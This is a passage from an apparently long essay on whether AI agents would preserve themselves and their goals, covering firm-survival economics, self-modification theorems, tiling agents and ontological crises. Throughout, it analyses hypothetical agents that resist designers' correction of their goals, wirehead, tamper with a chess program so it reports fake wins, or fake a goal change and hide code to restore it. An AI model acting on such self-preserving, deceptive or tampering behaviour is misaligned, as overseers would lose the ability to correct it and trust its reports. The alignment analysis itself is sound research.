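The firm's capital can therefore never rise above *b*\*. Suppose the firm does its accounts once a year. Whenever its capital stands at *b*\*, there is some chance that a run of losses will bring it to zero before it gets back to *b*\*. The firm starts each of these cycles with the same capital, so the hazard per cycle is constant and the firm is certain to fail eventually. Dutta and Radner prove that its expected lifetime is finite.

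A firm that keeps part of its surplus can do better. If it earns *m* a year on average, pays out a steady *w*, and starts with capital *y*, its chance of surviving forever is

1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*),

where *s* is the variance of its earnings per year and *m* is greater than *w*. Suppose the firm has $4 million, earns $2 million a year on average and pays out $1 million. Its net drift (average earnings minus payments) is 1. If the variance is 4, the chance of surviving forever is 1 − exp(−2), or about 86 percent. Most of the danger comes early. Once the reserve has reached $50 million, the chance of ever failing is about 1 in 70 billion.

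A profit maximiser with the same capital and earnings has no chance of surviving forever. At an interest rate of 5 percent, its threshold is about $7.1 million and its expected lifetime is about 610 years. But its payments are worth $36.5 million in today's money, compared with $17.7 million for the firm that pays a steady $1 million a year. The steady payer gives up about half of its possible profit for an 86 percent chance of surviving forever.

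Lasting forever need not cost that much. Dutta and Radner describe a firm that copies the profit maximiser but pays out slightly less each time and keeps the difference. When the profit maximiser would have gone bankrupt, the copy still has the money it held back, and from then on it pays out less than its average earnings. In the example, suppose the copy holds back 1 percent of each payment and later switches to paying $1 million a year. The profit maximiser pays out about $1.2 billion on average before it fails, so the copy typically has millions in hand by then. Its overall chance of surviving forever is about 85 percent.

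The copy gives its investors at least 99 percent of the largest possible profit and has almost the same chance of lasting forever as the steady payer. It only has to let its reserve keep growing. This considerably weakens the pessimists' case, because Berglas expected the survivors to be agents that want only to exist. A firm that maximised its chance of survival would never pay out anything, which in this example would raise that chance to 98 percent.

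Dutta and Radner also let the entrepreneur choose between safer and riskier ways of doing business. When the profit maximiser is almost bankrupt, it chooses the same mix of average earnings and risk as a firm that cares only about survival. As its capital approaches *b*\*, it moves to the option with the highest average earnings, however risky. Someone who watched it only when it was near bankruptcy might conclude that survival was its final goal.

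### Which firms are left after a long time

Investors in Dutta and Radner's model will fund a firm that holds money back, contrary to what Friedman's defenders might argue. These investors care only about expected returns, but they will accept any firm that matches the market rate. Suppose they can get $1.10 in today's money for each dollar they invest elsewhere, and a productive firm could give them $1.20. Its entrepreneur can offer $1.10 and leave the other ten cents in the firm. Only firms that can barely match the market rate have to maximise profit.

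The result holds even if new firms keep starting up. Suppose 100 firms like the one in the example start up every year, 99 of them profit maximisers and one that holds back 1 percent. Profit maximisers last about 610 years on average, so their number levels off at about 60,000. Of the 100 firms that start each century and hold money back, about 85 never fail, so their number keeps growing. These survivors match the number of profit maximisers after roughly 70,000 years and make up more than 90 percent of all firms after a million years.

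No real market stays the same for 70,000 years, so the theorem is little help in predicting which firms will be around in the next century. We can't test it with the figures from Daepp and colleagues either. We would expect a constant hazard from firms that hover below a fixed threshold, but most of the companies in those data disappeared for reasons other than running out of money.

Dutta and Radner discuss several cases in which their result might not hold. If investors can pay to rescue a bankrupt firm, a profit maximiser might survive through endless rescues. But if each rescue costs more than the last, investors will eventually let the firm close. A firm that hoards cash may also attract a takeover, and that threat could limit how much it saves. For firms that compete for customers, Dutta and Radner had only preliminary results, which suggested that profit maximisers would neither necessarily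 win nor necessarily fail.

Friedman's argument does work if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then have no reason to fund anything except a profit maximiser. Software comes closer to meeting this condition than factories do. Even with unlimited copying, each profit maximiser would eventually fail and new ones would take its place, so the population would go on maximising profit although none of its members lasted.

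### Counting firms or counting wealth

Profit maximisers may also be few but rich. Dutta and Sundaram (2001), in *Survival and the Art of Profit Maximization*, studied a population in which agents meet at random and may go bankrupt in each encounter. Some try to maximise their expected profit, and the rest try to maximise their chance of surviving the encounter. The survival-seekers always end up as more than half of the population, and can be nearly all of it. But the profit maximisers always hold at least half of the wealth, and their share can approach 100 percent. For example, if 10 profit maximisers had $60 million each and 90 survival-seekers had $5 million each, the profit maximisers would hold 57 percent of the money.

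Counting agents is the way to find out what a typical long-lived agent will be like, but wealth is the better measure for anyone worried about what most of the world's resources will be used for. Friedman was closer to the truth on that second measure.

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley also partly agree with Friedman. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, they model an economy where prices change as some firms grow and others shrink. Selection favours profit-maximising firms, but it doesn't make the economy as a whole efficient. Part of the disagreement is about what "profit" means. Dutta and Radner point out that some earlier evolutionary economists used the word for earnings rather than payments to investors, and a firm that maximises earnings has no reason to drain its reserve.

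Blume and Easley's earlier work concerned investors who never go bankrupt but whose wealth rises and falls. Even then, chasing the highest expected return can be a mistake. Suppose a gambler has a 60 percent chance of doubling her stake in each round and otherwise loses it. If she stakes 60 percent of her wealth each time, her expected wealth grows by 12 percent a round, compared with 4 percent if she stakes a fifth. With typical luck over many rounds, however, her wealth shrinks by about 8 percent a round with the larger stake and grows by about 2 percent with the smaller one. The larger stake's higher expected wealth comes from a few extraordinary winning streaks.

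Saving also matters. If the cautious gambler spent 5 percent of her wealth in every round, her wealth would shrink despite her sensible bets. Blume and Easley later showed that if traders can insure against every possible event, and the economy's total resources stay within limits, the traders who survive are those with the best combination of patience and accurate beliefs. How much they dislike risk makes no difference in the long run. An agent with a strange final goal could therefore survive in such a market as well as anyone, if it was patient and its beliefs were accurate.

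Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power may also outlast its rivals by giving up some profit, if doing so makes them lose more. Suppose two firms each make $10 million a year. One raises its output enough to lower the price, which cuts its own profit to $9 million and its rival's to $6 million. It is now less likely to survive than it was before, but more likely to survive than its rival. This wouldn't work for a small firm among thousands, because its output would barely affect the price.

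### How far ahead the agent looks

Dutta and Radner's model applies to any agent that has to divide its resources between its goal and its own safety and can't recover what it spends on the goal. For example, a paperclip machine can make its wire into paperclips or save it for repairs. If it discounts the future, it will keep a limited stock of spare wire and turn the rest into paperclips, and a run of accidents will eventually use up the stock.

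How long that takes depends on the discount rate. These are the results for a profit maximiser that starts with $4 million and has the same earnings as before:

| Discount rate per year | Threshold *b*\* | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.6 million | about 140 years |
| 5% | $7.1 million | about 610 years |
| 1% | $10.5 million | about 18,000 years |
| 0.1% | $15.2 million | about 1.9 million years |

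Cutting the discount rate to a tenth of its value makes the firm last more than a hundred times as long, although its reserve grows by less than $5 million. The firm still fails eventually at every rate in the table. With no discounting, there is no finite threshold, and an agent could let its reserve grow forever. But if a paperclip made in a thousand years counts as much as one made today, and waiting makes the machine safer, the machine may never make any.

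The model also assumes that once a firm is large enough, another dollar of capital adds less to its earnings than that dollar would earn in interest. But a machine that could use its wire to build more machines, which could then build others, would have a reason to keep expanding before it made many paperclips. Even if it was fairly impatient, its hazard rate could fall as it spread, until it ran out of room to grow.

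Some agents might be able to change the rules of competition. The LessWrong essay *evolution and freedom* argues that competition need not eventually leave only agents that maximise money, because intelligent beings shaping the future could even discard the market. The firms in Dutta and Radner's model can't do this, and they have to match the market's rate of return or go without funding. A singleton would have no investors to satisfy, but it could still run out of resources after a series of accidents, so it would have to decide how much to keep in reserve.

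As discussed in the previous section, an AI whose job is to look after people for centuries can't discount the future heavily. At 5 percent a year, the welfare of people living 500 years from now would count for about a forty-billionth as much as that of people alive today. An AI with a discount rate low enough for its job would keep a larger reserve and, going by the figures in the table, last far longer.

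## Whether a reasoning agent would keep its own goals

An AI can only look after people for centuries if it keeps running and keeps wanting to look after them. It might lose that goal by accident, for example because further training changes what it wants. It might also change the goal on purpose, though Omohundro and Bostrom think an intelligent agent would rarely choose to.

Suppose a machine that wants to make paperclips could rewrite itself to want to make thumbtacks instead. It can only judge the two futures by its present goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) says the machine would ask which goal leads to the most paperclips, and the answer will usually be its present one. The machine would approve of the change afterwards, but that wouldn't affect its decision because it doesn't care about thumbtacks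 when it decides.

The argument that an agent would keep its goals applies only to final goals, as Bostrom points out. A paperclip-making machine that learns that steel is cheaper than brass will start buying steel, but its final goal is still to make paperclips. An agent also has reason to spend only limited resources on protecting a goal, so some risk of losing it will usually remain.

Bostrom calls goal preservation "in a sense even more fundamental than survival". If the paperclip machine were offered two upgrades, one might scrap it and build a new machine that also wants paperclips and will make 120,000 of them. The other might keep its hardware and memories but make it want thumbtacks. It would accept the first and refuse the second. Many people would feel differently, because they value their own survival for its own sake. But software agents might copy themselves and swap memories,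 so Bostrom suggests it may make more sense to tell them apart by their final goals.

Gallow is sceptical about much of Bostrom's argument, but he agrees with this part. He found that even an AI with randomly chosen desires would lean towards keeping them. Suppose his imaginary AI, Sia, will pick one of five prizes tomorrow, and the value she puts on each is a random number between 0 and 1. If she keeps her desires overnight, she will pick the prize she now likes best, which is worth 0.83 on average. If her desires are replaced by unrelated ones, her choice will be no better than random by her current desires, so it will be worth only 0.5 on average.

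### When an agent's goals call for a change

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions, including one for goals that take too many resources to store. Suppose the paperclip machine's definition of a paperclip includes a long clause about paperclips made of ice. Storing the clause uses resources that could make 10 paperclips. The clause has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever mattering, and if it does, having it would be worth 50,000 paperclips. It is therefore worth 5 paperclips on average, and the machine should delete it. But if the machine has misjudged the chance and it is really 1 in 100, the clause is worth 500 paperclips and deleting it is a mistake.

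An agent may also have goals about its own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to become motivated by compassion. But some apparent changes of goal are a single goal with a condition attached. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. The AI will behave differently once it learns the answer, but it has no need to change its goal.

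Some human cases are harder to classify. A couple may decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, even though neither is fond of children now. Bostrom suggests they may already value becoming people who care about someone in that way, or they may value being parents, which involves a change in what they care about. He also thinks people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are.

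The remaining exceptions involve other agents, who may have preferences about the agent's goals or may treat it differently because of them. Miller and colleagues quote Omohundro's example of an agent that gives itself a desire to take revenge even when doing so would harm the agent itself. If potential attackers can see that the desire is real, they may leave the agent alone.

Bostrom adds in a note that an agent might also change its goals if it treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose, as some decision theorists think it should. It might adopt an altruistic goal because doing so would be evidence that similar agents had done the same. But it could get the same result by acting altruistically each time, without changing its goals.

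### Three kinds of agent that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, tested the argument for goal preservation mathematically. In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps and tries to get the highest total score. Its utility function is the rule that gives each step a score between 0 and 1. At any step, the agent can replace this rule with another. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

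- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by whatever utility function it will have at the time.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if rewriting itself would not affect them.
- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, and correctly predicts that rewriting itself would change its actions.

Their example is a chess-playing AI that enters its moves through a text interface. It discovers a bug: a certain command replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score. Suppose it has ten games left and gets a point for each win. It would win six games if it kept trying and none if it stopped. Each kind of agent would expect the following totals:

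| Agent | If it leaves its utility function alone | If it uses the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug because the new utility function will give it a point even when it loses. The ignorant agent expects to win six games either way, so it may or may not rewrite itself. It could also damage itself through carelessness, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer. The realistic agent knows that using the bug would make it stop trying to win, so it leaves the bug alone.

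Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold generally. If a realistic agent begins by planning perfectly, every version of itself that it creates will also choose the best actions according to the original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Bill Hibbard had already proved that leaving its goals alone is one of the best plans for such an agent. But the same is true of an ignorant agent, which rates some plans that ruin its play just as highly.

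The hedonistic agent could end up much like the dedicated survivor that Berglas predicted. Once every situation gets the top score, the agent can only keep collecting points. If it gets no points when it is off, it has a strong reason to stay on. Its survival would still be instrumental to scoring points, but it would behave almost as if survival were its final goal. Everitt and colleagues call this a survival agent and describe computer viruses as very simple examples. Unlike Berglas's survivor, a hedonistic agent could become one without competition. In other versions of the scenario, the rewritten agent doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down.

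One could object that the hedonistic agent never wanted to win at chess, so it has kept its goal. Miller and colleagues say this about an AI that tampers with the counter recording its progress. In their view, its goal was always a high number, and its designers were mistaken about what it wanted. Either way, the designers no longer have an agent that tries to win at chess.

If a realistic agent's designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what people value, it will want to turn that learning off. It won't tamper with its utility function, but Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

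### Trusting a successor that is hard to predict

A real agent couldn't foresee everything a smarter version of itself would do. If a chess program could predict every move of a better program, it would already play just as well. An agent that wants to improve itself therefore needs some general reason to trust its successor. Researchers have studied this problem with "tiling agents", which approve successors that have similar goals and will approve similar successors in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

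One strict approach is to demand proof. Everitt and colleagues mention Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code only when it has proved that the rewrite will help. Suppose a paperclip machine likewise acts only if it has proved that the action is good for paperclips. It plans to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms, the basic assumptions from which it proves everything else.

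The argument for trusting the successor seems simple. The successor will do only what it has proved to be good for paperclips, and whatever it proves is true, so whatever it does will be good for paperclips.

The problem is the claim that whatever the successor proves is true. Both machines use the same axioms, so the first machine would have to use those axioms to prove that everything provable from them is true. In particular, it would have to prove that if its axioms prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since 0 doesn't equal 1, the machine could then conclude that its axioms never prove 0 = 1, which means that they don't contradict each other. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind, if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic, can't prove its own consistency.

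In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved more generally that such a system can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The machine can therefore accept its successor's proof that some action is good for paperclips only if it can prove the same thing without the successor's help. It would have to do the successor's reasoning in advance, which would leave little reason to build the successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on tiling agents. The machine also can't prove that it should trust the proofs it will find tomorrow, so the problem arises even without an upgrade.

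The machine can avoid the obstacle by building a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose it starts with basic arithmetic and a list of 100 extra axioms, each stating that the system made up of arithmetic and the axioms before it on the list is trustworthy. The machine can then trust a successor that lacks the last axiom, which can trust one that lacks the last two, and so on. The extra axioms run out after 100 successors. Each machine can also prove less than the one before it, which is the opposite of what self-improvement should achieve.

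Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to stop the trust from running out, but thought these only partly solved the underlying problem. Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own later judgements. Roughly, if it found out that it would later be at least 90 percent sure of a statement, it would be about that sure of it now. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the reasoner never claims that its later judgements are certain to be right. But the reasoner needs far more computing power than any real machine has. It also only assigns probabilities and doesn't pursue goals, so it doesn't yet show how an agent with a goal should choose its successor.

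An agent that doesn't insist on proof can accept some risk that its successor will lose its goal. If the paperclip machine were 99.9 percent sure that a successor would keep its goal, and expected it to make twice as many paperclips, it should build the successor. But if each of a thousand upgrades carries an independent 0.1 percent chance of losing the goal, the goal has only a 37 percent chance of surviving them all. A more cautious machine could stop upgrading itself, but it might then fall behind its rivals.

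### Whether it is irrational to drop a goal

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Arguments like Bostrom's rely on means-rationality alone, because they are supposed to apply to an AI with almost any goal, however pointless.

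Southan and colleagues give the example of Ronya, who wants to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to drop this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She refused cake only after she had dropped the goal, so they conclude that she never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time.

The natural reply is that keeping the goal was itself a means to eating cake on Tuesday. A critic makes this point in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, using another of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she knows she will lose interest after the first day unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. The critic argues that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because at that point she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one. The paper already responds to this objection, arguing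 that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal, as long as it will no longer have that goal when it fails.

That answer would also excuse a woman who wants her sister to inherit her house but never gets round to signing a will. By the time the house goes to someone else, she is dead and has no goals. Yet she clearly failed to do what her goal required while she was alive.

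The timing problem also assumes that if Marian is irrational, she must be irrational at some moment. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum rejects this assumption because he thinks someone can be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment in it (Andreou 2023). A student who keeps putting off her thesis might be an example, if no single day's delay makes much difference. Marian's case isn't quite the same, because she wants a blue wall on only one of the two days.

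In the LessWrong discussion, Southan agrees that keeping a goal is usually useful and therefore usually rational. He denies only that dropping the goal would be irrational, and says that the paper doesn't predict what an AI would do. An agent could accept his view and still keep its goals if it cares how the future turns out by its present standards.

Another critic in the discussion made this distinction precise. An agent can judge each future moment by its present goal or by the goal it will have then. An agent that uses its present goal has a reason to protect that goal, while one that uses its later goals would want to switch immediately to a goal that is very easy to satisfy, as the hedonistic chess player does. Southan found it plausible that we will build AIs that use their present goals. But he pointed out that Omohundro and Bostrom wanted an argument that applied to any likely superintelligence,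 including one quite unlike people or today's AI.

He is right that means-rationality alone doesn't show that an agent would keep its goals. The timing problem applies to agents whose goals guide what they do now but give them no preference about a future in which they have lost those goals. One example is a machine that bends any wire in front of it into a paperclip but has no preference about what happens to tomorrow's wire. An AI that wants people to be well looked after in 500 years does have such a preference. Dropping its goal today would make the future worse by its own standards, so it has a reason to keep it.

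Even an agent like that may not protect every part of its goal. One critic imagined an AI that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. If killing people would never help it make more paperclips, it loses nothing by dropping the second part, because its behavior would stay the same. Everitt and colleagues' theorem allows harmless changes like this. But the AI might be wrong about what will help it make paperclips, and once it had dropped that part, it would have no reason to restore it.

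### Changing a goal to win trust

Miller and colleagues describe agents that change their goals because they benefit from doing so. An agent would normally do this only if it expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of what it wants.

Suppose Alice has enough wire for 1,000 paperclips. She will give it to the paperclip machine if the machine promises to do a job for her afterwards, which would use up 200 paperclips' worth of wire. Once the machine has the wire, doing the job would only reduce the number of paperclips. Alice realises this and keeps her wire, so the machine makes no paperclips. But if the machine had openly rewritten itself to treat a broken promise as being as bad as the loss of 5,000 paperclips, Alice could trust it. It would get the wire, do the job and make 800 paperclips.

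The machine might not need to go this far. If it expected to make many similar deals, it could keep its promises to protect its reputation. It could also leave some wire with a third party as a guarantee. But Miller and colleagues point out that reputation means less for an agent that can rewrite itself, because it could cheat Alice and then regain trust by changing its goals. Once everyone knows it could make itself honest, they may also be suspicious if it doesn't.

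Being unable to lie has drawbacks, however. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if they can't tell which it is. If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so attackers will infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If a raid means a loss of 10 for the AI and the castle's destruction means a loss of 100, an AI that can't lie loses 50 on average, while one that everyone knows can lie loses 10.

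An AI might even change its goals to take advantage of its enemies. A machine built to maximize the number of paperclips could openly make itself hate green ones while still wanting all other kinds. Its enemies might then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would increase the total.

None of this contradicts what Everitt and colleagues proved about realistic agents, because they assume that what an agent observes doesn't depend on how it has rewritten itself. This means nobody in their model can respond to a change in the agent's goals, whereas the deal over the wire depends on how Alice responds.

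A series of such changes can still leave an agent working against its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip-maker and a thumbtack-maker that form an alliance and, to gain each other's trust, rewrite themselves to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. The allies agree because the three of them could make so many thumbtacks together that the deal is worthwhile by the allies' new goals. The former paperclip-maker now wants to get rid of paperclips, although each change looked like an improvement at the time.

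The paperclip-maker could have avoided this if the first change had included a refusal to make any later change that was bad by its original goal. But the thumbtack-maker might then have trusted it less, because it would still have been partly loyal to that goal. The paperclip-maker would have done better still if it had only pretended to change, or had hidden a program that would later restore its old goal. Its partners would know this and look for hard-to-fake evidence that the change was real. After a real change, the machine would also want to search its code for a hidden program of this kind, because it would no longer want its old goal back.

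The authors present all this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, but they dispute the strong claim that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept that an AI far more powerful than everyone around it could keep whatever goal it had, since it wouldn't need anyone's trust. They expect an AI with a few powerful rivals to make some changes to its goals.

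They expect much larger changes if many equally advanced AIs are fighting over scarce resources, any AI that falls slightly behind its rivals dies, and the AIs don't agree to limit the competition. Suppose each AI gets more resources if it gives more weight to being a good partner and less to its original goal. An AI that gave 50 percent of its weight to paperclips would lose to one that gave them 40 percent, which would lose to one that gave them 30, until hardly any interest in paperclips was left. This is close to the outcome Berglas predicted, but here each AI chooses to give up most of its goal because it would otherwise die and achieve none of it. If the AIs could agree on a minimum weight for their original goals and detect cheating, they could all keep much more of them.

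## How learning can change what an agent wants

The paperclip-maker that rewrote itself to gain allies changed its goal on purpose. An agent can also come to pursue a different goal without deciding to, because it has learned more about the world.

Suppose engineers build a machine to keep a room at 20 degrees and teach it classical physics. They define temperature by the movement of atoms, which the machine models as tiny balls with exact positions and speeds. It then learns quantum mechanics, a better model of the world that doesn't contain the balls its goal refers to. Until the machine works out what its goal means in the new model, it can't tell which plans are good. Peter de Blanc (2011) gives a similar example in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* and calls this problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and what states the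 world can be in.

A goal that concerns only the agent's sensory inputs, like AIXI's, would avoid the problem, because those inputs stay the same whatever theory explains them. But a machine whose only goal is for its thermometer to read 20 degrees could put the thermometer in a cup of warm water. De Blanc finds such goals unsatisfactory because designers care about the temperature of the room.

An agent with no way to translate its goal might behave oddly. The encyclopedia entry *ontology identification* describes a machine that wants to make diamonds, which it understands as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Its designers knew nothing about nuclei, so in effect it values only diamonds whose atoms have no parts. When it finds evidence that real atoms have parts, real diamonds are worthless to it. It would then act on the tiny chance that its universe consists of indivisible atoms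 after all, perhaps arranged into a giant computer that simulates quantum physics.

### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc's method looks for the old states that each new state most resembles. Let φ(*i*, *s*) be the probability that new state *s* corresponds to old state *i*, and let *U*(*i*) be the value that the agent put on old state *i*. The value of the new state is then

*U*′(*s*) = φ(1, *s*) × *U*(1) + φ(2, *s*) × *U*(2) + ...,

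with one term for each old state.

His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

To find the probabilities, de Blanc adds a second translation, from the old model to the new one, and checks how closely the models' predictions match after translation. A computer translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts one step ahead there, and translates the prediction back. It then compares the result with what the new model predicts directly. It makes the same comparison in the other direction, and also compares what the agent would see. Each mismatch adds a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the translated prediction gives little probability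 to an outcome that is likely under the other model. The computer starts with random translations and keeps making small changes that reduce the total penalty.

The best of ten runs matched the two new ends with the old ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle square matched the old second and third squares with a probability of about half each. The agent's new goal therefore gives the right end a value of 1 and the other squares a value of 0, which seems correct.

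The translation is still imperfect. If the agent steps right from the middle square, the five-square model predicts that it will reach the fourth square, but the translated prediction gives that only a 36 percent chance and gives the right end 50 percent. No translation could get every step right, because crossing four squares takes three steps and crossing five takes four.

These errors do no harm when only the right end matters. But suppose the four old squares had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points. The method would give the five new squares values of 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Another reasonable translation would space the values evenly, at 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. Suppose the agent must then choose between the second square and a gamble with a 30 percent chance of the right end and a 70 percent chance of the left. The gamble is worth 0.9 on average, so the agent should refuse it under the first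 translation and accept it under the second. The translations differ in whether they treat the second square as the same place as before or as a quarter of the way along the corridor, and the old goal doesn't determine which is right.

Colthurst (2013) raised a similar problem. Suppose a robot wants to get as far as it can along a line of 10 positions, then discovers there are 100. If each old position corresponds to ten new ones, the robot gains nothing by moving from position 10 to position 19, then gains a whole point by moving to position 20. A commenter replied that de Blanc's probabilities can change gradually and smooth out the jumps. In the corridor they do so only partly, since the steps at the ends are still worth twice as much as those in the middle. Colthurst would give the robot "meta-preferences" for goals with certain properties, such as being smooth, symmetrical or simple.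 But someone has to choose these meta-preferences as well, and different choices lead to different goals.

The penalty is also a choice. In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader objected that the paper doesn't explain why it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can change if the two distributions it compares are swapped. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor, his program found several translations that no small change could improve, so an agent that stopped searching early might adopt a different goal.

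An agent can also learn that something it values includes cases it had never distinguished. Carbon-14 atoms have two more neutrons than ordinary carbon atoms but form the same bonds. The diamond machine has to decide whether they count as carbon, and *ontology identification* compares this to people deciding whether chimpanzees count as persons. Ten independent yes-or-no questions like this would leave 1,024 versions of the goal, all of which could agree about every diamond the designers had in mind.

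### Concepts that survive a better theory

Some concepts carry over from one theory to the next without any such choices. People measured temperature long before they knew much about atoms, and they kept using thermometers after quantum mechanics was developed. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem in *Natural Latents* about when a concept is certain to carry over.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is temperature. Take two well-separated parts of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Either part alone is enough to work out the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one part don't help predict the other. They call a concept with both properties a natural latent. Suppose another model makes the same predictions about the two parts and has its own variable that accounts for everything they have in common. The parts have the temperature in common,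 so the temperature can be worked out from that variable.

They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. For example, the other model might use a complete description of one part of the gas as its variable. A goal about a single molecule in the other part could then get lost, because that description would not show what the molecule was doing.

This helps with the machine that heats the room, but the theorem has limits. It requires both models to make the same predictions about the observations in question, whereas an agent often changes its model because the old one made a wrong prediction. The corridor example doesn't meet this requirement, since the old model predicts that the agent will reach the wall one step too early. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that natural latents don't always exist. Temperature is one, but that doesn't show that "looking after people" is.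 And even if the new model contains the right information, the agent still has to connect its goal to that information.

### New wants and new categories

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways learning can change what an agent pursues. In motivation drift, the agent comes to want something new, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, it keeps the same goal but interprets the world differently. The paper's example is someone who wants to protect pets, decides that cows should count as pets, and so starts to protect cows.

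They also describe two kinds of deliberate tampering. An agent can hack its motivation by making its goals easier to satisfy, like the hedonistic chess player in the previous section. It can also hack its representations. For example, an agent that wants fluffy rabbits might build a simulation that shows it rabbits.

Motivation drift happens in people because things that predict a reward become rewarding themselves. Someone may first want money because it buys food and later enjoy having money for its own sake, so that an instrumental goal becomes a final one. Herd and colleagues say that designers could prevent this by fixing an AI's goals in advance and making it work out afresh how each action would affect them.

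Giving an agent a single final goal and preventing anything else from acquiring value makes representation drift more dangerous. Suppose a Christian helps the poor because God commands it, then loses her faith. Many people in her position keep helping, and Herd and colleagues suggest that this is because helping has become valuable to them in its own right. The process that makes people's goals drift can therefore also preserve a goal after the belief behind it is gone. If obeying God had been her only final goal and nothing else could acquire value, she would have no reason left to help.

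It's less clear whether representation drift changes a final goal at all. The person who starts protecting cows may think she always meant to protect animals like cats and dogs, and has only now noticed that cows are among them. But someone who hired her to look after cats and dogs would think her goal had changed.

### Values that shift without converging

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that gains in intelligence usually change values. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares the basic orthogonality thesis to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. The strong version of the thesis is that an agent can become much more intelligent without any special difficulty in keeping its goal. Taylor calls the opposite extreme, the view that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases,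 the diagonality thesis. The philosopher Nick Land, who inspired some of her thinking, holds that this point is intelligence itself.

Taylor rejects both views. According to her obliqueness thesis, some of what guides an agent falls between values that learning doesn't change and beliefs that converge as agents learn. This part changes as the agent thinks, but it may still differ between two agents that have thought for a very long time.

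One of her arguments uses the previous section's idealised reasoner, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Some statements can't be proved or disproved from its axioms, and the reasoner could settle on almost any probability for them. But it can't easily tell in advance which statements these are, and it keeps changing their probabilities as it makes them consistent with one another. If an agent stored its values as such probabilities, its values would change as it thought, without converging on everyone else's.

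Taylor also argues that behavior doesn't reveal where beliefs end and values begin. Suppose Ann thinks that rain tomorrow is as likely as not. Bob thinks the chance is only 25 percent, but he cares three times as much about what happens on a rainy day as on a dry one. Rainy and dry outcomes carry equal weight in Bob's decisions (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1), as they do in Ann's. If Ann and Bob otherwise care about the same things, they will make the same choices about umbrellas, picnics and bets on the weather. Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments, and it doesn't rule out a separation inside the agent, since Bob's brain might store his forecast and his preferences in different places.

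She also points to moral philosophy. People who have thought hard about personal identity, for example, seem more likely to accept that a perfect copy of a person would be conscious. She finds it hard to describe such changes as new facts applied to an unchanged set of values. But people who choose to spend years on these questions may have been unusual to begin with.

Ontological crises are the best support for Taylor's view, because de Blanc's agent had to settle questions that its goal left open. Taylor doubts that anyone will find a satisfactory way to translate goals, since any measure of how badly two models fit seems to her more like a preference than a requirement of reason. Still, the failure of a few early attempts is weak evidence that the problem has no solution, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem suggests that some goals can be translated intact. Nobody has measured how much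 values depend on intelligence. Taylor guesses that the angle between the two is about 3 degrees, which would make her view almost the same as the diagonality thesis, while one reader guessed 60. She admits it is unclear what the number would measure.

### Agents with many small values

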